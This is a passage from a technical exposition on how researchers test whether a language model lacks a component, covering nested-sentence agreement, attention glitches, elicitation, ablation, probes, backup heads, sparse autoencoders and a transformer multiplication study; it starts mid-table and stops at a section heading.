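| Long, nested | *The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids* | Poor | Worse than chance when the subjects differed in number |

Distance alone cannot explain this pattern. The long successive sentences have the same gap between the embedded subject and its verb, and the network handled them almost perfectly. In the nested sentences, it did better on the main verb than on the embedded verb, even though the main verb is always further from its subject. Recordings from the most important unit showed that it kept the main subject's number throughout the embedded clause.

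This is a much better argument than one from failure alone, because the researchers derived the prediction from the network's internals before testing it. Someone who saw only the failure could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network had no long-range mechanism. It had a working one, but it lacked either a second one or room in the first for another number.

The same paper reports a test of 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who each read 540 sentences one word at a time and reported any violation they noticed. Like the network, they made more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb. In the long nested sentences, however, they stayed marginally above chance on the embedded verb (p = 0.028). The students had completed 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, covering every sentence type with different words, and they received feedback after every trial,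 while the network had no such practice or feedback. The tasks also differed, since the network chose between verb forms and the students looked for several kinds of mistakes.

Attention heads can look back at every earlier noun, so there was no reason to assume that a transformer would have the same limit. Lakretz and others tested four transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). The models were nearly perfect on short nested sentences, but three added words took their accuracy on the embedded verb below chance in one condition, with a plural main subject, a singular embedded subject and a plural noun just before the verb. They stayed above chance on the main verb. The published version, by Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), turned the comparison with humans in the title into a question: *Can Transformers Process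 Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) pairs *The keys that the man holds are for his car* with *The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car*. In the short sentence, *man* is right beside *holds*, so a model can get the verb right from the last word alone. The three added words increase the distance between *man* and *holds*, but they also remove that shortcut and put another noun beside the verb. In the condition where the transformers fell below chance, the main subject and the last noun both agreed with the wrong verb form, and accuracy alone could not show which was responsible. Replacing *near the cabinet* with three adverbs would keep the distance and remove the extra noun.

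Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the human participants had received instructions and training while the transformers had received no prompt at all. Lappin reports that Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex structures. The larger model beat people on almost all of them, and both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen also pointed out that two examples give less information than the human participants had received. According to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), he noted too that even trained people were near chance when they first met the hardest structures.

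The objection refutes the claim that transformers in general cannot handle these sentences. It is weaker evidence about the particular models in the earlier study, because Chinchilla was also much larger than GPT-2, the main model family there. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence for the effect of the prompt, because the weights stayed the same. A model can also do better than people and still make many mistakes. Michaelov and Arnett cite the same study as evidence that even large models often fail at harder grammatical tasks.

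### What newer models do

More recent models do much better on nested sentences, although the studies mostly test comprehension, not verb agreement. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked questions about sentences such as *The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat*. GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 90%, compared with 32.3% for people. The people had two practice items, and the models had a few worked examples that contained none of the difficult structures. The comparison still favours the models in one respect, because the people saw each word for 400 milliseconds, could not reread the sentence and had five seconds to answer, while a transformer can attend to every word until it answers.

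The study also shows how much a result can depend on the way a model answers. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 25% on these sentences and gained 61 percentage points when the researchers let it write out its reasoning first. Reasoning lowered the score of the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, by 27 points. Extra working space changed the DeepSeek model's result, although *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) claims that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change what models do on such sentences. The gain doesn't show that the model can solve the sentences in a single pass, because written reasoning lets it break the problem into steps and read its own notes.

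Models still become less accurate as nesting deepens. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, varied nesting from one level to six and asked 9,720 questions about 360 sentences. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell steadily from about 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. Half the sentences described implausible events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. From the third level on, the models did better on the plausible half, and by the sixth level the gap was more than nine percentage points. They were therefore relying partly on what usually happens in the world, which helps with plausible sentences and misleads on implausible ones.

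Each extra level of nesting also added a noun and a verb, lengthened the sentence and gave the models more relations to keep apart. The results show that more deeply nested sentences are harder for these models, but not whether the difficulty comes from nesting, length or the number of competing nouns.

Smaller models still make errors in agreement itself. In the study by von der Malsburg and Padó, all eleven transformers showed interference from a plural noun in a prepositional phrase, as in *the slogan on the posters*. When the competing noun was the main subject and the tested verb belonged to a relative clause, the models differed markedly, so a failure in one of them would have been weak evidence about transformers in general. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) links persistent errors across relative clauses to neighbouring words that fit together well even though the sentence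 is wrong. On that explanation, the errors come from a strong competing preference, so they could occur in a model that still tracks the subject.

### Occasional failures

A model can have a component that retrieves distant information and still make mistakes because the component is imprecise. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using a task that requires remembering a single bit. Each string is a sequence of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction *w* writes the next bit to memory, *i* means the next bit should be ignored, and *r* means the next bit must repeat the last one written. The bit after *w 0 i 1 i 1 r* must therefore be 0. Bits after *w* and *i* are random, so a model that retrieved nothing would get about half the bits after *r* right.

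The models trained on strings of 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. On average, 10% of the instructions were writes, 10% were reads and 80% were ignores. The tests used sparse strings, with 98% ignores, and dense ones, with 10%. Sparse strings have far longer gaps between writes. Well into a training string, the chance that the previous 100 instructions include no writes is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰), compared with more than 1 in 3 in a sparse string.

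The transformers could appear perfect on new strings like those in training, but they made scattered errors on both of the other kinds. The number of errors varied between training runs and within a single run. By contrast, a one-layer LSTM was perfect in all 100 runs after training on a twentieth as many strings. This does not conflict with the failure on nested agreement, because the flip-flop task requires a network to hold one value, whereas the nested sentences required two. Language models with around 10 billion parameters could also learn the task from examples in the prompt, but they made rare errors that became more likely in longer strings.

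A short memory alone does not explain the transformers' errors. A model that used only the last few tokens would do no better than guessing on most sparse strings, but the transformers were mostly right. They also made errors on dense strings, where the last written bit is usually close. Liu and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer can represent a solution, so the architecture is capable of the task.

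A working attention head could still fail at long range in at least two ways. The first is dilution. Suppose the correct position gets a weight of 148 before normalization and every other position gets 1. With ten other positions, the correct one receives 94% of the attention. With 250, it receives only 37%, even though the head is the same. The second is choosing the wrong one of several earlier writes, which can happen even when the head attends to only one position, if its weights are slightly unsuitable. Training that encouraged sharper attention reduced errors about tenfold but never eliminated them.

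The rate of failure therefore matters. A model that gets 1 read in 1,000 wrong has unreliable retrieval, which is a problem for anyone who needs perfect recall, but that error rate is poor evidence that the retrieval mechanism is missing. To support that inference, the model should do no better than guessing, even when the researcher varies the gap and the surrounding material.

### Drawing the ability out

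If a model fails consistently, a better prompt or a little training may still bring the behaviour out. Researchers call this elicitation. Unlike training, a prompt does not change the weights, so if a model succeeds with one, its weights already contained some way of doing the task. This may not be the component the researcher had in mind, because worked examples can give away the answer format or a shortcut, or engage a general ability to learn from examples. Examples without the structure under test, like those Amouyal and colleagues used, make it less likely that the prompt taught the solution. Testing the same examples with scrambled answers would help to show how much of the improvement comes from the format alone.

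Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) changes a model's weights. If the model starts copying repeated sequences after a few dozen steps, this suggests that it already had induction heads, but fine-tuning could also have built them, especially if most of the parts were already there.

The researcher therefore needs to know how quickly a model without the component would learn. To find out, they can fine-tune such a model on the same examples, in the same order and at the same learning rate, and compare how many steps each model takes to learn. For induction heads, the control could be a model that never formed them because it trained only on very short texts. It should match the first model as closely as possible in size and architecture. An ordinary one-layer model would not work as a control, since it cannot form induction heads however long it trains.

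The three possible results below again use invented numbers. Each number is how many fine-tuning steps it takes before the model correctly predicts at least 90% of the tokens in the second copy of a random sequence, made up of tokens that did not appear in the fine-tuning examples.

| Result | Model under test | Control without the component | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3,000 | The component was probably there already |
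| 2 | 40 | 60 | Fine-tuning builds the behaviour quickly, so fast recovery tells us little |
| 3 | 2,800 | 3,000 | The model probably had to build the component |

Fast recovery is evidence for the component only to the extent that models without it recover more slowly. Several runs of each model would show whether the difference in recovery speed is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. An intermediate result, such as 600 steps against 3,000, could mean that the model had a previous-token head but no induction head to use its output. It could also mean that the control was worse at something unrelated, which would be less likely if both models learned a different new task at about the same speed.

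A model that does not recover at all is harder to interpret. The learning rate may be wrong or there may be too few examples, and some long-range tasks, such as multi-digit multiplication, are hard to learn through ordinary fine-tuning even if the architecture can represent a solution.

If the step counts are inconclusive, changes inside the model can settle the question. The researcher measures every head's prefix-matching score and copying strength at checkpoints during fine-tuning. If a head's prefix-matching score stays at 0.8 while its effect on the correct token grows from weak to strong, training has amplified an existing induction head. If all the scores start near 0.02 and one rises along with accuracy, training has probably built a new one. A head might also match prefixes well from the start but lower the logit of the token it attends to, as several did in the copy-discouraged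 model of Şahin and colleagues. If fine-tuning reversed that effect, it would have added the copying half of the component to an existing attention half.

Even then, the head might not contribute to the recovery. To check, the researcher can take the fine-tuned model and remove the heads that already matched prefixes before fine-tuning. If copying fails again, but removing the same number of other heads has little effect, the recovered behaviour depends on parts the model had before fine-tuning.

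## Searching inside the model for the component

A researcher with access to the weights can also look for the component directly. Some searches take much more computation than others. Scoring attention patterns takes a few runs of the model, while replacing the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs. It makes sense to start with the searches that need few runs, since their results show which parts of the model to test with the longer ones.

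A search that finds nothing, like a failed behavioural test, is absence of evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to both. Suppose a researcher starts out 80% sure that a model has induction heads, and the search wrongly reports them in 5% of models without any. An empty result lowers the probability to about 17% if the search finds induction heads in 95% of the models that have them, but only to about 68% if it finds them in half of those models.

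### Attention patterns

The search that takes the least compute gives every attention head a prefix-matching score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) does this with 1,000 common tokens repeated twice. A high score shows only where a head attends, not whether it promotes the token there or whether the model depends on the head.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) warns that a high score alone does not establish a head's importance for in-context learning. The paper replicates, in three models, Yin and Steinhardt's result that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for worked examples. But the harm from removing induction heads kept growing later in a text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. A researcher who tested only short prompts would therefore underestimate the importance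 of induction heads.

If every head scores near chance, no single head is doing the standard lookup on this kind of input. Two heads that each give the right token 30% of their attention might still do the lookup together, and a head that works only on natural text would not show up.

### Direct contribution to the output

The next search asks how much each head adds to the logit of the correct token. Let $o_h$ be the vector that head *h* writes at the last position, and $w_t$ the direction that the model uses to score token *t*. Most transformers also divide the final vector by a measure of its size, σ. The head's direct contribution is then roughly

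$$c_h(t)=\frac{w_t\cdot o_h}{\sigma}$$

In the *Barack Smith* example, a head that adds 4 to the logit of *Smith* and 0.5 to that of *Obama* raises *Smith* relative to *Obama* by 3.5. This measurement needs no extra runs, and a positive result shows that the head pushes the output towards the correct answer on these prompts.

If a search for direct effects on the output finds nothing, the model may still contain a component that acts indirectly. A previous-token head, for example, may contribute almost nothing directly because it works by influencing where the induction head attends. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) searched separately for heads that respond selectively to induction and for previous-token heads. In Pythia 1B the two searches selected entirely different heads, yet removing either set reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction task to near zero. A search limited to the output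 stage would therefore have missed part of the circuit. This evidence is thin because even before any heads were removed, the three models tested got only 1% to 4.8% of the answers right, so accuracy had little room to fall. In OLMoE, one of the three, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it, to 1.3%.

The measure also becomes less reliable further from the output. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use this to explain why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They also found neurons whose weights clearly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, but which did not contribute to the model's true/false answers or worked against them. The direction a component writes in is therefore a poor guide to what it does for the model.

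### Probes

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's internal states. If it succeeds on new examples, the states contain information about that quantity, but the model may not use it.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model used the information their probes had found. They built sequences from blocks that arranged a few tokens in several fixed orders, then repeated and shuffled the blocks, so the same token could have different successors in different blocks. Probes on the outputs of several attention heads predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a block was of the same type as the one before. The researchers then removed one of these heads from Qwen2.5-1.5B and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head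 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely stopped favouring those from the right type of block.

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so its accuracy should be compared with baselines. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, trained a probe to separate real words, plausible invented words and illegal letter strings in Pythia-160M. It was right 93.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing and 35.2% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Illegal strings break into more tokens than real words, so token count could explain part of the probe's accuracy. A second comparison matched the number of tokens, and the probe still separated real words from scrambled ones 86.9% of the time.

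A probe may miss information the model contains because the probe has the wrong form. Suppose two internal values are each +1 or −1 at random, and the model records a fact by whether they match. A linear probe, which adds up weighted values, cannot reliably recover the fact, even though the product of the two values gives it exactly. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong layer or token position, or given the probe too few examples. A more powerful probe would miss less, but it might learn to calculate the answer itself, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

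### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests what a model does without a component. A researcher replaces an attention head's output with zeros, its average value or its output on another prompt, then measures the behaviour again. If performance falls much further than after removing comparable heads, the model was relying on that head. If performance barely falls, the model can carry out the function without the head, though the head may still have performed that function before its removal.

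This makes a missing behaviour hard to study, because a model that already fails has no success to take away. The researcher needs either a graded score, such as the probability of the correct token, or easier prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds.

A large fall in performance after a deletion can also come from general damage to the model. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, deleted two directions from the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B and removed 89.5% of its improvement on repeated random text. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which lowered the correct token's probability by a factor of about 5,400 (geometric mean). Deleting random directions did almost nothing, so the chosen ones mattered, but such broad damage makes it hard to call them specific to copying.

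The choice of replacement matters too. In the set-up that Ahmad and colleagues use, a component takes different values on a true statement and its false counterpart. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two values, and Δ the value on the other statement minus the value on the current one. Setting the component to *v* then gives it a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is 1 when the component has its normal value, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it has the value from the other statement. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, so the neuron signals falsity more strongly than it did on the false one. On the false statement, zero gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the researcher meant to remove. Setting the neuron to 2 would have removed the signal in both cases.

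Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another, and the results depend on which run is patched. Suppose either of two attention heads can produce the answer alone. If a researcher patches a state from a failed run into one head during a successful run, nothing changes, because the other head still works. A researcher who tested each head only this way would conclude that neither mattered. However, patching a state from a successful run into either head during a failed run restores the answer.

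### Making an empty search informative

An empty result is useful when the researcher can show that the search would have found the component if it were there. To show this, the researcher first needs to know what score to expect by chance. The prefix-matching score for evenly spread attention falls from about 0.014 with 50 random tokens to about 0.0007 with 1,000, so a cutoff chosen for one length doesn't suit the other. The researcher should also compare the best head's score with the best score that chance would produce among all the model's heads, which is higher than the score expected of any one head.

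An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture produces without learning. Wang scored how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions a later head reads from. In untrained models, 2–3% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and another 2–3% scored that far below. In trained models, 70–89% were that far above or below chance. In GPT-2 small, 47% were above chance, so scoring higher than in an untrained model is far too weak a test for identifying important connections. Wang therefore also compared each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind, which reduced 28,512 candidate connections to 1,051. The strongest candidate for feeding each induction head was a known previous-token head.

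A positive control is a model that contains the component, and the researcher runs the same search on it. One success is not enough to show that the search is reliable. Even if the search finds the component in all of 20 such models, its true detection rate could be as low as 86%, because a search with that rate would succeed 20 times in a row about one time in 20. The researcher can also weaken the component in a control model until the search no longer finds it, for example by multiplying the component's output by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.1.

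That gives a detection threshold to report. Reporting "no head whose removal reduces copying by more than 5%" instead of "no induction heads" lets others check the claim and see how weak a head the search could have missed. But a threshold for single heads can miss a function that many of them share. If thirty heads each supply 3% of the effect, none reaches 5%, although together they supply 90%. The researcher should therefore also remove heads in growing groups, starting with the highest-scoring ones. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* does this, and draws its random comparison heads from outside the 300 highest-scoring heads to exclude those under study.

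### When removing the best head does little

Saldaña Ulloa's tests of eight small open models show how far attention scores and ablation can disagree. In each model, the study found the head with the highest prefix-matching score, replaced its output with zeros and measured the change in a copy-completion score. It compared this change with those from removing each of 24 random heads. The intact models scored between −11.4 and −17.7, and a positive change means worse copying. In the table, *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the top head's effect exceeded the random average.

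| Model | Top prefix-matching score | Change without the head | *z* | Change without the MLP in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | −0.09 | 0.258 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.056 | −1.50 | 0.123 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.109 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 9.57 | 0.144 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 0.89 | 2.158 |
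| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 4.25 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | 2.07 | −0.270 |

Every top score is far above the roughly 0.011 expected from a random head, but removing the head had a statistically significant effect in only three of the eight models (OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M). With 24 random heads, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/25, or 0.04, so any one of these results could be luck, but getting three by luck is unlikely.

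Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of the effect here. Removing the head changed the score by nearly the same amount in Pythia-410M and DistilGPT-2, but only the change in Pythia-410M differed significantly from the effect of removing random heads. The three significant changes were about 4%, 9% and 1% of the intact models' scores, so most of the copying survived even in these models. In Pythia-70M the change was about 12%, but removing random heads often did similar damage. That model has only 48 heads, so a random sample of 24 is half of them and may well include others that matter for copying.

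The paper describes the MLP's effect as comparable to or larger than the head's. But its figures show that removing the MLP did more harm than removing the head only in the five models where the head's effect was not significant. In Pythia-410M, the MLP's effect was also larger than the head's, but removing the MLP improved copying. To check specificity, the study also removed the top induction head in Pythia-160M, which left the model's ability to distinguish real words from illegal strings essentially unchanged.

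Wang removed more heads from GPT-2 small than the earlier ablation did, and measured how much lower the loss was on the second copy of 128 random tokens than on the first. Holding five induction heads at their average output removed 60.8% of that improvement. Doing the same to 30 heads, including those five, removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size from the same layers. Someone who looked only at the earlier ablation might conclude that the model has no working induction heads.

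The other 25 heads account for the remaining 33.9 percentage points, or about 1.4 points each if they contribute equally. An effect that small would be easy to mistake for noise. Wang regards these heads as redundant, though some might pass information to the induction heads, as previous-token heads do. Removing them all at once cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Removing every induction head

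If removing one induction head is not enough, a researcher can remove all of them, as Saanum and colleagues did in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They identified the induction heads with a standard test on random tokens repeated twice, set those heads' outputs to zero and tested the models on the shuffled blocks. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3B model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect.

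In the smaller models, no other mechanism could do the task once the induction heads were removed. That is good evidence that the heads were necessary, but it doesn't rule out a second mechanism in the intact model. Such a mechanism might depend on the induction heads' output, or fail because zeroing the heads puts later layers into states that never occur in ordinary use. Removing random heads makes general damage a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, since zeroing heads that write strongly on this task may disturb later layers more than zeroing random ones.

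The 3B model's remaining accuracy could come from a second route, but it could also come from heads that fell just below the cutoff for an induction head. Saanum and colleagues found heads outside their induction set that learned to attend to the right context, and removing the induction set would have left these heads in place. The task may also allow partial success without copying. Each block contains every token exactly once, so a model that only ruled out the tokens already used in the current block would sometimes guess correctly.

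To establish that there is a second route, a researcher would first lower the cutoff and remove the borderline heads as well. If accuracy stayed above chance, they would then find the components now responsible for it and show that removing them from the intact model also affects accuracy. Plain repeated sequences would make a useful comparison, because these results come from a harder task than the standard induction test.

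### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing a component can also cause later components to make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A well-studied case is the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the right and wrong names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backup heads along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

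A researcher who measured only the change of 0.28 would greatly underestimate the name movers. Ablation shows how much worse the model does without a component after the other components have adjusted, which can be much less than the component normally contributes. The backups are easy to underestimate too, because they do little while the name movers are working.

Gong and colleagues prove that a class of searches can fail to detect a backup. Suppose one head writes nothing unless the main head's signal disappears, and another never writes anything relevant. In the intact model, both can have the same activation and the same effect on the output when nudged, and removing either can have no effect. A score based on those measurements can't distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head, even though the backup begins to matter once the main head is gone.

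Their method therefore measures each candidate twice. For a candidate *u* and a set of removed heads *S*, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(u\mid S\ \text{removed})-\mathcal{E}(u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when *u* is removed. If removing a head has an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.40 once the name movers are gone, its score is 0.38, and it is probably a backup. An irrelevant head would score about zero.

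The eight known backups serve as a positive control. The new score ranked a backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the original heads. The method needs a starting set of heads, so it is of little help to someone who has not yet found any part of the circuit.

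Ahmad and colleagues doubt that components switch on in this way. They argue that some later components constantly counteract an earlier one, and that removing the earlier one just reduces this opposition. To test this, they changed the signal in one or two important neurons by graded amounts, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If a component switches on, its response should stay flat and then rise, whereas constant opposition should produce a straight line. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three amounts predicted the responses at intermediate amounts fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

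Most of this evidence comes from a single true/false task. In the name-finding circuit, three of the ten heads that could be tested did not follow the same rule. Gong and colleagues showed that performance drops sharply when the name movers are removed and the backups are held at their original outputs. That result fits either account, because holding the outputs fixed prevents the backups from changing for any reason. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads, which fetch earlier information, were removed one by one, the backup response grew and the suppression of copying nearly disappeared.

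The final rescaling step can also produce a little apparent repair. If removing a large component reduces σ from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by about 11%, even though no other head has changed. Ahmad and colleagues found that this explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

The two main accounts have different consequences for a search. A constant opponent is already active in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of its response from the weights. A fully dormant backup has no visible effect until something else fails. A researcher who finds that removing a head makes little difference should therefore repeat the test with the head's likely backups held at their original outputs. If performance now falls sharply, the head mattered and the backups were compensating for its removal.

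### Missing entries in a feature dictionary

Some components are features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that stand for some property of the text. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal vector from a few of them:

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i d_i+\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the model's vector, *b* is a constant, $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, $f_i$ is how strongly that entry is active, and ε is the error left over. The model may have a feature even if no dictionary entry corresponds to it. The dictionary is a second model with its own training goal, and the feature may be in ε, where the original model can still use it.

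Training usually balances a small error against a penalty for using entries. In a common version, if a feature has strength *s*, is independent of the others and has an entry to itself, the best activation *f* minimises

$$(s-f)^2+\alpha f,\qquad f\ge 0$$

The loss is lowest at *f* = *s* − α/2, or at zero if that would be negative. A feature that is always weaker than α/2 therefore never gets an entry, however often it occurs. Rare features can also be left out. Suppose an entry for a common feature saves 0.5 units of loss each time, in one token out of 100, while an entry for a rare feature saves 3 units, in one token out of 10 million. On average the common feature saves nearly 17,000 times as much, so a dictionary of limited size will favour it, even though the rare feature might matter for a dangerous but unusual behaviour.

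Even a strong, common feature may have no entry of its own in the dictionary. Barez and colleagues list several known problems, including dead features, duplication, absorption, splitting and instability between training runs. In absorption, a specific entry takes over part of a general one. For example, an entry for the word *snake* may also carry the information that the word begins with *s*, so the entry for "begins with *s*" does not activate on *snake*. In splitting, several narrow entries replace one broad feature, and a search for the broad one finds nothing. Instability shows most clearly that a dictionary can lack a feature the model has. If two training runs on the same model produce different entries, a feature missing from only one of them cannot be missing from the model.

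These dictionaries also suit some components better than others. An induction head selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and a list of directions in the residual stream may capture the head's output without showing how it selects those tokens. Wang avoided reconstruction error by mapping heads and neurons directly, but this left learned features out of the map.

Before concluding from a missing dictionary entry that a model lacks a feature, a researcher can train a probe for that feature on the original vectors, on the dictionary's reconstruction and on the leftover error. If the probe works on the original vectors and the error but not on the reconstruction, the dictionary has lost the information. If it works on the reconstruction, the information is probably spread over several entries. If it fails on all three, the researcher has another null result and needs to show that the same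 probe succeeds in a model that has the feature.

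## Supplying the missing part and seeing whether the behaviour returns

When a search for a component finds nothing, a researcher can add the component and see whether the behaviour appears. This works best with two models that are as alike as possible, except that one succeeds at the task and the other fails. The researcher looks for something that only the successful model has, adds it to the failing model, and tests that model again. Even before adding it, the researcher can ablate it in the successful model to see whether that model then fails, and can use the successful model as a positive control for any probe that finds nothing in the failing one.

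The most direct way to supply the part is to transplant it from a trained model that has it into one that lacks it, and change nothing else. A researcher can also build a fixed version by hand and train the rest of the model around it, or change the training so that it rewards the model for building the part itself. Results from these last two methods are harder to interpret, because the model may also change in other ways during training.

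If the behaviour appears, that doesn't show that the part was missing. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. The researcher should also supply something irrelevant of about the same size, and supply the part to the model that already succeeds. If either change helps as much as the repair did, the repair probably gave a general benefit rather than replacing a missing part.

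### Why multiplication depends on distant digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, applied this design to the multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Let $s_k$ be the sum of the products that belong in column *k*, and $r_k$ the carry out of that column, with $r_{-1}=0$. Then

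$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor$$

The running value $\hat c_k$ is the column's total, including the carry from the previous column. Its last digit is the answer digit $c_k$, and any digits before it form the next carry. The columns for 8331 × 5015 are as follows.

| *k* | Products in the column | $s_k$ | Carry in | $\hat c_k$ | Answer digit | Carry out |
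|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the answer digits from the bottom up gives 41779965. Each answer digit can depend on every product in its own column and in all the columns before it. For example, changing the lowest digit of one factor, from 8331 to 8332, changes the product to 41784980, which differs in the fourth and fifth digits as well as the lowest ones. The middle columns are the hardest because they combine several products with a carry that depends on all the columns to their right.

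### One model that multiplies and one that doesn't

Bai and colleagues' two main models were transformers with two layers and four attention heads. Both started from random weights and trained on the same 80,800 problems, with the digits reversed so that the models produced the least significant digit of the answer first. One was trained in the standard way, on only the problem and the answer.

The researchers trained the other model with implicit chain of thought. At the start of training, each example also contained the written working. For 8331 × 5015, this includes 41655 (8331 × 5), 83310 (8331 × 10) and their running sum, 124965. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. After 13 passes, this model answered all 1,000 held-out problems correctly without writing out any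 working. The model with standard training got about 1% right, even after 60 passes.

To find out which inputs each model used, the researchers randomly changed one digit of a factor and measured the change in the logit of each answer digit, using 1,000 problems for every combination of input and answer position. In the successful model, the middle answer digits responded to the low digits of the factors, as they should. In the failing model, much of this dependence was missing. This test is better evidence of a missing dependence than a wrong answer is, since a model could use all the right digits and still get the arithmetic wrong.

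They also trained linear probes to read $\hat c_k$ from the second layer, between its attention heads and its MLP, for columns 2 to 6. The probes made much smaller errors on the successful model than on the failed one. A linear probe can miss information, but the poor result on the failed model is more informative because the same method worked on a model of the same size.

The attention patterns suggest how the successful model assembles the running value. At many positions, each first-layer head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and the model stores the result there. At the position of $b_2$, for example, one head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$ and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$. When the model produces $c_2$, second-layer heads attend to that position and a few others and retrieve the stored results. The two layers form a tree, with pairs of digits as its leaves and an answer digit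 as its root. The evidence for the tree comes from attention maps averaged over 1,000 problems. A stronger test would disrupt one storage position and check that only the answer digits that depend on its products go wrong.

A head cannot multiply two digits simply by attending to both. If it gives 60% of its attention to one digit and 40% to the other, it writes 0.6 times one digit's vector plus 0.4 times the other's. This sum can identify the pair, and a later MLP can compute the pair's contribution to the answer.

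The models also differed in how they represented digits. In the final layer of the successful model, the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. The failing model showed no obvious pattern. Six wave-like functions of the digit explained a median of 84% to 99% of the variation, depending on the part of the successful model examined. The same functions would explain about 56% of the variation in random numbers, so the structure is real but less striking than it first appears. This structure could be part of what makes multiplication possible or a by-product of learning it.

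### Repairing the failing model

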